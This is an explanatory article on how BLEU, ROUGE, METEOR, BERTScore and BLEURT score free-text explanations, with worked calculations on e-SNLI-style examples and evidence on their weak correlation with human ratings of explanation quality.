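# Whether BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and MAUVE measure the quality of free-text explanations

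## Free-text explanations and the qualities people want from them

A free-text explanation is one or more sentences in ordinary language that give the reason for an answer or decision. Language models produce them for many kinds of output, such as verdicts on factual claims and labels on social media posts. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) contrast them with highlights, which only mark words already in the input. Free text can bring in knowledge from outside the input, which makes it more expressive and usually easier to read. It is also harder to grade because there are many ways to write a good explanation.

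Researchers often grade a system's explanations by comparing them with explanations that people wrote for the same items, usually with scores borrowed from other areas of language research. BLEU (from machine translation) and ROUGE (from summarization) count shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of words, and MAUVE compares whole collections of text. Whether a higher score means a better explanation depends on which qualities people want, and an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others.

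### One label, two explanations

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track," and its hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard." An annotator explained the contradiction label by writing, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Someone else might have written, just as correctly, "The animal cannot run in two places at once," which shares only the word "in" with the first explanation.

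Suppose a system produces the sentence about two places. That sentence is the candidate (the explanation to be scored), and the annotator's sentence about the yard is the reference. A score based on shared words will be close to zero, although few readers would fault the candidate.

Examples like this are common. For contradictory and neutral pairs, Camburu and colleagues accepted an explanation as correct if it gave at least one of the reasons for the label, so two annotators could both follow the rules and give different reasons. In *LiTEx* (2025), a study of such differences, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not typically wear the two together, and the other that people do not wear a tank top in Alaska. A trained annotator sorted the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning. The explanations of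 each item all defended the same label, but for 613 items (61.2%) they used more than one kind of reasoning.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, measured word overlap between explanations in a dataset where the same four annotators labelled every item and explained their labels. When all four chose the same label, their explanations shared on average about 35% of their words and 12% of their two-word sequences. When they split across three different labels, their explanations shared 32% and 10%. A second dataset showed a similarly small gap in shared words, 40% against 37%. Word overlap therefore barely distinguishes people who agree about the answer from people who do not. Camburu and colleagues also found low overlap between human explanations. When they scored one explanation of each item against two others, they got a BLEU of 22.51 out of 100. Partly for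 that reason, they judged BLEU unreliable for their task and graded explanations by hand.

### Fluent, plausible, faithful, helpful

Fluency is how well the sentences read as ordinary language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the system's answer, and helpfulness is how much it improves a reader's ability to understand, predict or act. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (the thesis's term for helpfulness) as complementary, because a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process.

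A known flaw in the inference data shows how an explanation can have one of these qualities without another. Camburu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, found the right label 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three labels. This was possible because certain words were associated with particular labels. "Sleeping", for instance, appeared mostly in hypotheses that contradicted their premises.

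Now imagine a system that has picked up this habit. It reads that a dog is running on a track, then that the dog is sleeping, and answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping". Consider some explanations it might attach:

- "A dog cannot run and sleep at the same time." This is fluent and plausible, and it is unfaithful, because the running played no part in the answer.
- "The second sentence contains the word 'sleeping'." This is fluent and faithful. As a reason for calling the sentences contradictory it is not plausible at all.
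- "Race dogs wear numbers." This is fluent and has nothing else to recommend it.

How helpful an explanation is depends on the reader. A language learner who wants to see why the sentences conflict gets more from the explanation about running and sleeping. An engineer who wants to know when the system will fail gets far more from the one about the word "sleeping", and the plausible explanation would mislead the engineer.

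Plausibility varies with the reader too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. It also cites studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021), a survey, reports the view that an explanation people trust, but which is neither accurate nor faithful, could be the worst case. So plausibility is not a weaker form of faithfulness, and a more plausible explanation is not always better for the reader.

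### What makes a score valid

A score is valid for a quality if it changes with that quality, not just with something that often accompanies it. Suppose that weak systems write garbled sentences and reason badly, while strong systems do neither. A score that depends only on fluency would then correlate with human judgments of the reasoning. The correlation would disappear among systems that all write fluently, because the score doesn't depend on reasoning.

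A human-written reference carries no information about how a system reached its answer. The annotator who wrote about the race track saw two sentences and a label, and knew nothing about any system that would later explain the same item. Wiegreffe and Marasović accordingly list agreement with human explanations as a way to evaluate plausibility. Even for plausibility, the method is questionable when there is only one reference. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it risks reducing diverse but valid perspectives to one standard.

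Researchers often don't state which quality a metric is meant to measure. In *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a meta-analysis of papers on text generation, two annotators read 50 papers and examined 183 mentions of automatic metrics. They agreed in 21% of cases that the paper stated what the metric measured. The rate was 12% for BLEU, 11% for ROUGE and zero for BERTScore. When papers did name a quality for BLEU, it was coherence in one, relevance in another and content retention in a third. The sample is small and the annotators' agreement was moderate, but the results still clearly show that papers often leave the quality unstated.

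### Correlation, by item and by system

The standard check on a metric is to have people rate some explanations and compute how closely the metric follows the ratings. Pearson correlation measures how near the two sets of numbers come to a straight line. For metric scores x and human ratings y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so it depends only on whether the metric and the people put the items in the same order.

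Either can be computed over single explanations, for an item-level correlation, or over each system's averages, for a system-level comparison. The results can differ greatly. In this invented example, three systems each write three explanations, and the ratings and scores are listed in the same order.

| System | Human ratings (1–5) | Metric scores (0–100) | Mean rating | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
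| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30, 50, 10 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 36, 12, 51 | 3 | 33 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 55, 15, 38 | 4 | 36 |

Across the three systems, the mean metric score rises with the mean human rating, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations both equal 1. Across the nine individual explanations, both correlations are close to zero (Pearson −0.02, Spearman 0.09). A developer could therefore use the metric to choose system C, but not to filter out bad explanations. Dropping every explanation that scores below 20 would remove two rated 3 and one rated 4, and would keep the worst explanation, which scores 30.

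Averaging explains the gap. Errors on single items partly cancel in a mean, so even a weak or indirect link between a metric and quality can be enough to rank systems that differ substantially in quality. A perfect system-level result on a few systems is also weak evidence because it can happen by chance. Three systems have only six possible orders, so a metric that assigned random scores would rank them correctly one time in six.

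### Why the scores persist, and how often researchers use them

Human ratings cost time and money, so researchers often collect them for only a small subset of the generated explanations, as a quality check, as Sun notes. To limit the cost, for example, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) did not repeat the human evaluation for the English material they added to an earlier collection in *ProBel*, a dataset of Arabic and English propaganda with explanations. Automatic scoring can cover thousands of explanations quickly, and the same software with the same settings will return the same score next year, which a panel of raters will not. *Order in the Evaluation Court* adds another reason: older datasets typically supply a single reference for each item, and overlap with that reference is easiest to calculate.

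The meta-analysis used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed the set to 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. About 95% of these used some automatic metric. BLEU is still used most in translation research, where it appeared in 81.5% of papers. That is 2.63 times its rate in the other papers, which implies a rate of roughly 31% there. Even in translation, its use fell from 88.6% of papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. Before the narrowing, 2,384 papers used BLEU, 1,838 used ROUGE and 886 used BERTScore.

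A newer method is the LLM judge, a large language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare texts. Under 1% of papers used one before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. These trends are probably more reliable than the figures for automatic metrics. In a check on 110 papers, the extracted records matched human readers about 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge, but only about 75% of the time on whether it used automatic metrics. The figures also cover text generation in general. Only 101 papers in the wider pool are about explanation generation, so evaluation practices there could differ.

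Recent papers still score explanations by their similarity to references. *Explainable Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Dependency-guided Large Language Model* (2026) reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore against human references for explanations of the sentiment in social media posts. On one dataset, a change to the method raised BLEU from 33.55 to 35.36 and BERTScore from 92.55 to 92.75. These scores don't measure whether the new explanations are more convincing, or to whom. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which studies the effects of storing a model's numbers at lower precision, uses a related score, BARTScore, and explicitly ties it to plausibility, alongside a second metric that needs no reference. Kmainasi and colleagues also report BERTScore, but an OpenAI model wrote their reference explanations from the correct labels and marked passages,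 so a high score means that an explanation resembles another model's writing.

*From Issues to Insights* (2026) uses an LLM judge to evaluate explanations generated from software project records, after first considering BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (another overlap score) and BERTScore. The paper found that these scores frequently penalized valid paraphrases and missed small factual errors, such as a file limit of "500MB" where the correct figure was "50MB".

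## How BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and related metrics compute a score

BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT each take a candidate and a reference and return a number. They differ in what counts as a match and how they combine matches.

One example can illustrate how all of these metrics work. The premise says a man is asleep, the hypothesis says the same man is playing the guitar, and the label is contradiction. An annotator writes the reference explanation, "a man cannot be sleeping and playing guitar at the same time". The first candidate, "a man can be sleeping and playing guitar at the same time", changes only "cannot" to "can", but this reverses the meaning, so it no longer explains why the sentences are contradictory. The second candidate, "someone asleep cannot perform music", gives the annotator's reason in other words.

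### BLEU

Human evaluation of machine translation could take months, while developers were changing their systems daily, so *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a quick substitute. It assumes that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and it measures closeness by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two share.

For each n, BLEU computes a precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to inflate. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" gets 7/7, because every one of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word earns credit at most as often as it occurs in a single reference. "The" occurs twice, and the precision falls to 2/7. In general,

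pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / Σ count in candidate

where both sums run over the candidate's distinct n-grams.

Eleven of the twelve words in the "can" sentence are in the reference, so p₁ = 11/12. Because of the changed word, two of the eleven two-word sequences ("man can" and "can be"), three of the ten three-word sequences and three of the nine four-word sequences don't match the reference, so p₂ = 9/11, p₃ = 7/10 and p₄ = 6/9.

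BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues chose this because precision drops roughly exponentially as n grows, and the geometric mean allows for that by averaging the logarithms of the precisions.

Precision alone also favours very short candidates. The two-word candidate "of the" scores perfectly against any reference that contains the phrase. The usual remedy would be recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. But BLEU was meant for several references at once, and a good translation uses only one of the wordings they offer. So BLEU has a brevity penalty instead. With c for the candidate's length and r for the reference's,

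BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The "can" sentence is as long as the reference, so its penalty is e⁰ = 1. The product of the precisions is 0.35, and its fourth root is about 0.77. (Papers often multiply BLEU by 100, which would make this 77.)

The correct candidate scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Only one of its five words, "cannot", appears in the reference. Many implementations avoid this by smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small number. One common scheme counts half a match for the first n-gram length with no matches, a quarter for the next and an eighth for the one after. Here that raises the score to about 0.03, after a brevity penalty of 0.25 because the candidate has five words and the annotator's explanation has twelve.

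Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test collection. Their version adds up the counts over the collection before dividing, so zeros almost never occur. They expected scores on individual sentences to depart from human judgment, for example when a system writes "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such differences should cancel out over a collection if the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from several translators with different styles. To check how many references this takes, they picked one of four translations at random for each news story, and the ranking of the five systems stayed the same. But two of the five were human translators, and their BLEU scores were far from those of the machines. This made the test easier than choosing between two similar systems, and it did not test scores for single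 explanations. Banerjee and Lavie, in *METEOR* (2005), called BLEU scores for single sentences potentially meaningless because of the zeros.

### ROUGE and METEOR

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), adapted the counting to summaries. A summary should cover what matters in a document, so ROUGE-N divides by the reference's n-grams instead of the candidate's, which makes it a recall score:

ROUGE-N = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / Σ count in reference

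ROUGE-L drops the fixed length n and looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. From its length come a precision, a recall and a combination of the two:

P = LCS / candidate length, R = LCS / reference length

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, F is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually called F1. In the summarization contests for which Lin developed the metric, β was so large that only recall mattered.

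For the "can" sentence, the longest common subsequence has eleven words, so P, R and F1 are all 11/12, or about 0.92. For the correct candidate, the longest common subsequence is the single word "cannot", so P is 1/5, R is 1/12, and F1 is 2/17, or about 0.12.

Lin's example shows why word order matters. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores differ, at 0.75 and 0.5. A similar problem arises when an explanation swaps cause and effect. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues point out in *BERTScore* (2019) that BLEU penalizes such a swap only mildly when the two clauses are long. The effect is visible even with short clauses. If the reference is "the ground is wet because it rained", the candidate "it rained because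 the ground is wet" has a perfect ROUGE-1 of 1, a ROUGE-L of 0.57 and a BLEU of 0.51.

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie also built for translation, loosens the definition of a match. It pairs each candidate word with at most one reference word, first by identical form, then by identical stem ("computers" and "computer"), then by synonymy in a lexical database. From the number of pairs it computes precision P and recall R over single words and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

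Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then groups the matched words into chunks, which are stretches that are contiguous and in the same order in both texts, and subtracts a penalty for fragmentation:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

Later versions make these constants adjustable. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) gives a general form in which the weight on recall, the size of the penalty and its exponent are all parameters.

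The "can" sentence has eleven matches in two chunks, so the penalty is 0.003 and the score is 0.91. The correct candidate has one match in one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5, the maximum, and the score is 0.04. Even if the synonym step also paired "asleep" with "sleeping" and "perform" with "playing", the three matches would be scattered across the reference and the score would reach only 0.13.

| Score | "a man can be sleeping and playing guitar at the same time" (wrong) | "someone asleep cannot perform music" (correct) |
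|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.77 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 0.82 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| METEOR, exact matches | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Even in translation, a metric's agreement with human ratings can depend heavily on averaging scores over many sentences. In Banerjee and Lavie's own results on Chinese-to-English output, METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.964 across whole systems, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Across the individual sentences of each system, METEOR's correlation averaged 0.331.

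### BERTScore

The correct candidate fails on every row of that table because those metrics count matching words, and "perform music" and "playing guitar" share none. In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Instead of requiring identical words, BERTScore compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words.

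The language model first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token an embedding. These embeddings are contextual: the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Every reference token is then paired with whichever candidate token is most similar to it, and the average of those similarities is the recall. Doing the same from the candidate's side gives the precision:

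R = (1 / number of reference tokens) × Σ over reference tokens of the highest cosine

P = (1 / number of candidate tokens) × Σ over candidate tokens of the highest cosine

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The following table shows the calculation for a shortened pair, with "cannot play guitar" as the reference and "cannot perform any music" as the candidate. The cosine values are invented.

| Reference token | cannot | perform | any | music |
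|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| play | 0.42 | **0.80** | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| guitar | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | **0.75** |

The highest value in each row is in bold. Recall is the average of these values, (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83. Precision is the average of the highest values in each column, (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.74. F1 is 0.78. Counting only exact word matches would give one match in four.

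BERTScore uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token has already been paired. It has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so a candidate that repeats a word closely matching the reference keeps a high precision, and only recall can fall because of what the repetition left out.

Averaging over tokens also limits how much one word can affect the score. In the "can" sentence, suppose the eleven unchanged words match their counterparts at a cosine of 0.95, a little below 1 because the new word alters their context. Even if "can" matched nothing, at a cosine of 0, the score would be 11 × 0.95 / 12, or 0.87. It could fall much further only if changing "cannot" to "can" considerably shifted the embeddings of the other words. Experiments on reversed meaning can test whether this happens in real models.

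Users can give some words more weight than others. The weight is inverse document frequency (idf), which for a token w is

idf(w) = −log(share of reference sentences that contain w)

If "a" occurs in 90% of the references and "guitar" in 1%, their weights are about 0.1 and 4.6, so "guitar" counts more than forty times as much. This is sensible for translated news, where rare words tend to convey the content, but it can give too little weight to words that matter in explanations. "Cannot" is a natural word for explaining contradictions. If a quarter of the references contain it, its weight is about 1.4, less than a third of the weight of "guitar", so naming the wrong instrument would lower the score more than leaving out the negation.

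A second option addresses the range of the scores. Cosines can in principle run from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScore values crowd into a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences from the web for each language and model, took the average score b of these unrelated pairs, and rescaled:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

An unrelated pair now scores around 0. The formula only shifts and stretches the scale, so it doesn't change the order of the candidates or any correlation with human ratings.

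BERTScore was also tuned on translation data. A language model has many layers, each with its own embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues chose the layer to use from each model by how well it performed on translation data from 2016. They then evaluated the metric on the output of 363 translation and image captioning systems.

### BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings

BERTScore uses a language model's embeddings but a fixed rule for comparing them. Sellam, Das and Parikh, in *BLEURT* (2020), trained the comparison too. Their model, a version of the language model BERT, reads reference and candidate together and condenses the pair into a single vector v. The score is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, plus a constant:

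ŷ = Wv + b

Training adjusts W, b and the language model to minimize the squared difference between ŷ and a person's rating of the candidate.

Human ratings are scarce, so an earlier stage of BLEURT's training uses artificial ones. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and altered them in three ways: filling in blanks with a language model, translating the text into another language and back, and deleting random words. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered text. For each pair, the model learned to predict several signals, including the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore and whether a separate classifier labels one text as entailing or contradicting the other. The classifier's labels give BLEURT some exposure to contradiction, which the other four metrics lack. How much effect this exposure still has after the final training depends on the human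 ratings.

Those ratings came from translation and, in a further experiment, from data-to-text systems, which turn database entries into sentences. On translation data from 2017, BLEURT's average correlation with ratings of single sentences was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.48 for BLEU. The raters judged how well one sentence conveyed the content of another, not whether a reason was good, so even when the text is an explanation, BLEURT predicts a translation rater's opinion. Sellam and colleagues also warn of "quality drifts", in which systems improve and a metric trained on ratings of older output may fail to distinguish the best of the newer systems.

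### What the calculation leaves out

Every formula above takes two inputs, the candidate and the reference. Everything else, such as the language model or the word weights, is fixed in advance, so the score can change only if one of those two texts changes.

None of the metrics takes the premise, the hypothesis or the label as input, so these affect the score only through what the annotator wrote about them. If a candidate adds a claim that the premise supports but the annotator didn't mention, precision falls by as much as it would if the premise didn't support the claim.

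The score also doesn't depend on how the system reached its answer. The explanation about running and sleeping from the previous section gets the same score whether the system compared the two activities or reacted to the word "sleeping" alone. Kmainasi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their evaluation of propaganda explanations with BERTScore, BLEU and METEOR, and leave checking the explanations against the model's decision process to future work.

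The reader is missing as well. A sentence has one score, whether a language learner or an engineer is going to read it.

### One reference for many valid explanations

Reference-based scoring treats the reference as a gold standard, as *References Matter* (2025) notes of summarization. How much harm this does depends on the task. Tavakolian and colleagues survey these metrics for systems that send a sentence over a noisy channel, where the reference is the original sentence and the system has one meaning to recover. A translator can choose the wording, but the source text still determines the content, while someone explaining a label can choose both.

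The reference may also be bad. Narang, Roberts and colleagues, in *WT5?!* (2020), trained a language model to give an answer followed by an explanation, and scored the explanations by BLEU on two datasets. One dataset, a collection of commonsense questions, includes "What do you fill with ink to print?", with the answer "printer" and the human explanation "health complications". Any sensible explanation of that answer gets a BLEU of zero. Narang and colleagues advised readers to treat the BLEU scores on this dataset cautiously, and wrote that BLEU "can only loosely measure" explanation quality in any case.

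Collecting more references helps when one of them happens to resemble the candidate. In the guitar example, adding the reference "someone who is asleep cannot perform music" raises the correct candidate's best ROUGE-L from 0.12 to 0.83. Adding "people do not play instruments in their sleep" instead, an equally good explanation, leaves the score at 0.12 because that reference shares no words with the candidate. Even with three or four references per item, the score still depends heavily on whether one of them happens to use similar wording.

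Adding references makes the metric fairer to unusual correct explanations, but it doesn't lower the scores of wrong explanations that stay close to an annotator's wording. The metric uses the best match across all references, and adding more can't reduce that score. The misleading "can" sentence therefore still scores at least 0.92, however many correct explanations are added.

The metrics also differ in how they handle multiple references. BLEU pools them and caps each n-gram's count at its highest count in any one reference. METEOR uses the score from the best-matching reference. Lin defines ROUGE the same way, but his software leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results. With two references, this gives the mean of the two separate scores, so the correct candidate in the example would get about 0.48 instead of 0.83. According to *Repairing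 the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, *BLEURT* suggests taking the maximum without weighing it against the mean, and most neural metrics come with no instructions for handling multiple references.

### Why raw values mislead

A BLEU score of 30 has no fixed meaning, in part because BLEU can be calculated in several ways. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) lists settings that papers often leave out: the number of references, the treatment of length, the longest n-gram and the smoothing. Scores also depend on how the text is prepared, especially on tokenization, the rules for splitting it into words (such as whether "rich-text" is one word or two). Post scored the output of a single translation system under several common schemes for preparing the text. The scores differed by around 1 point on average and by up to 1.8, more than many papers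 report as an improvement. In another comparison, adding a second reference raised the score of the same output from 22.04 to 25.25.

Published BLEU scores for explanations show a larger discrepancy. Narang and colleagues' largest model, WT5-11B, had a published BLEU of 33.7 on e-SNLI. Schuff, Yang and colleagues, in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), recomputed BLEU from the same explanations and got 29.01. They attribute the higher figure to version 1.3 of SacreBLEU, a tool that Post wrote to standardize the calculation. The next-best system in their comparison scored 27.10. Comparing that with WT5-11B's published score gives a lead of 6.6 points, but the lead is 1.9 when both scores are calculated the same way.

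The differences can be even larger for single sentences. In *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of systems that describe computer code in English, changing the tokenization moved one example's score by more than 15 points under one variant of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another. ROUGE scores also vary with the software. *CiteBench* (2022) found that switching between two packages changed ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because one of them reduces words to their stems by default. SacreBLEU prints a record of its settings, and BERTScore produces a similar code. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) reports a BERTScore code that identifies the language model, the layer, the word weighting and the rescaling. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found researchers copying BLEU scores from earlier work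 without knowing how the text had been tokenized, and often omitting the SacreBLEU settings.

A score of 1, or 100, is also unrealistic, even for people. Papineni and colleagues' better human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. On e-SNLI, human explanations scored 22.51 against each other, and WT5-11B scored higher than that on either calculation. The comparison is rough because the software and the number of references differ, but a model could plausibly beat the human score without explaining any better than people do. WT5-11B trained on a very large number of the annotators' sentences and can learn their most common phrasings, while each annotator wrote in a personal style.

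BLEURT's scale has no fixed reference points. In Schuff and colleagues' comparison, every system has a negative score, from −0.871 for the weakest to −0.511 for WT5-11B. These scores can rank the systems, but they don't show whether the best one is good.

BERTScore's main problem is that even mismatched texts score well above zero. A metric's chance floor is the score it gives when a text is paired with a reference written for a different item. For BLEU, the floor is close to zero. Kmainasi and colleagues measured BERTScore's floor on ProBel, their propaganda dataset, by pairing each reference explanation with a random one in the same language. It was 0.58 in Arabic and 0.63 in English. These explanations all serve the same purpose and probably use similar phrases, so their floor is likely to be higher than that of the random web sentences used in BERTScore's standard rescaling. Rescaled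 scores could therefore still overstate how much a candidate shares specifically with the correct reference.

After training on the task, models scored 0.663 in Arabic and 0.718 in English. Both scores are about 0.09 above the floor for their language, so the English score is higher mainly because its floor is higher. An untrained model scored 0.657 in English, which is close to the trained model's score but only about 0.03 above what a random explanation scores. Using the ProBel floors as b in the rescaling formula gives roughly 0.20 for the trained model in Arabic, 0.24 for the trained model in English, and 0.07 for the untrained model in English.

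In Arabic the untrained model scored 0.381, far below chance, because it answered every Arabic item in English, so the low score is not evidence of poor reasoning. Kmainasi and colleagues also computed BERTScore with AraBERT for Arabic and BERT for English, which is another reason not to compare the raw scores across languages. Raw scores from different papers can have the same problem. An earlier system scored 0.706 on the Arabic test items and Kmainasi and colleagues' bilingual model scored 0.664, but the two studies computed BERTScore with different language models, so the 0.042 gap does not show which system's explanations are closer to the references.

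## Correlation with human ratings of individual explanations

A metric that ignores the premise and the reader can still agree with human ratings if the explanations people like tend to resemble the references. Item-level correlations measure how closely the metric's scores track those ratings.

If metric scores and human ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that the higher-rated of two random explanations also has the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.7, the figure is about 75%. Most of the correlations that researchers have found for explanations are 0.3 or lower.

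### Ratings of clarity and informativeness

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) tested the metrics on ExBAN, a collection of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events influence others. In the first, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. In the second, cloudy weather affects both the rain and a sprinkler, and either can wet the grass. In the third, a harvest and a subsidy affect the cost of a product, which affects whether people buy it. The researchers asked 85 people, most of them experienced with computers, to explain the diagrams in their own words. After removing failed attempts, they kept 250 explanations, all written by people and very uneven in quality.

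A second group of 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity (how clear the meaning is). Each explanation received at least three ratings. Clinciu and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more as good and the rest as bad, and dropped an explanation if the two counts differed by one or less, which left 142 explanations. An explanation with exactly three ratings stays only if its ratings are all good or all bad, so the filter removes many middling texts and makes the remaining ones easier to rank with any metric.

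The choice of references also helped the metrics. Clinciu and colleagues took them from the explanations that received top marks on both scales, so a high score meant a text resembled explanations these raters already liked. The correlations were still modest. The table gives Spearman correlations for informativeness on each diagram and for both qualities over all diagrams. BLEU-2 counts sequences of up to two words, and BLEU-4 sequences of up to four.

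| Metric | Alarm | Grass | Cost | All, informativeness | All, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

BLEU-4 correlates poorly with human ratings largely because it is almost always zero, so it can't rank most explanations against each other. Of the nine example explanations in the paper, eight have a BLEU-4 of 0.00, including three with perfect ratings.

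A different problem is that an explanation can share words with the reference just by naming the parts of the diagram, even if it makes no sense. For the cost diagram, one participant wrote that harvest and subsidies dictate the cost, and that whether anyone buys the product depends on the cost. This explanation had a median rating of 7 for both informativeness and clarity. Another participant wrote, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??", which got 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. ROUGE-1 is higher for the bad explanation (0.36 against 0.25), BERTScore is 0.20 for both, and only BLEURT is clearly higher for the good one (0.51 against 0.30).

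Ratings of informativeness and clarity correlated with each other at 0.82, which makes it hard to tell which quality the metrics track. Raters occasionally scored the two differently, as when they gave "The grass is getting wet" 7 for clarity and 1.5 for informativeness, but there are too few such cases to show that a metric tracks only one of them.

### What rater disagreement and sample size can explain

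The ExBAN raters disagreed a good deal, and no metric can correlate perfectly with ratings that are partly random. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.377 for informativeness and 0.319 for clarity, even after Clinciu and colleagues removed the contested explanations.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Treat alpha as the correlation between two individual raters. The Spearman–Brown formula then estimates the reliability of k raters' combined judgment:

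R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α) = (3 × 0.377) / (1 + 2 × 0.377) = 0.64

A perfect metric could be expected to reach a correlation of at most the square root of R, or about 0.80. Dividing BLEURT's 0.39 by this maximum gives 0.49, an estimate of its correlation with noise-free ratings. The same calculation gives 0.16 for BLEU-4. These estimates are rough because the researchers used medians and some explanations had more than three ratings. But the maximum would have to be about half as high for noise alone to explain why the best metric reaches only 0.39.

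Sample size matters more when comparing metrics with each other. The usual approximation for a 95% interval converts the correlation r to z = arctanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. For BLEURT's 0.39 on 142 items, a rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.52. This range includes BLEU-2's 0.33 and ROUGE-L's 0.29.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether two metrics differ, because both metrics scored the same explanations and their errors may coincide. The Williams test allows for this by including the correlation between the two metrics. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia et al., 2025), a review of metric validation, traces the recommendation to use such tests back to 2014. Even if BLEURT and BLEU-2 correlated with each other at 0.9, which would make the test quite sensitive, the difference between 0.39 and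 0.33 would give a test statistic of only about 1.7, below the 1.98 needed for significance at the 5% level. BLEURT's leads over BLEU-4 and METEOR are significant even if BLEURT is uncorrelated with those metrics.

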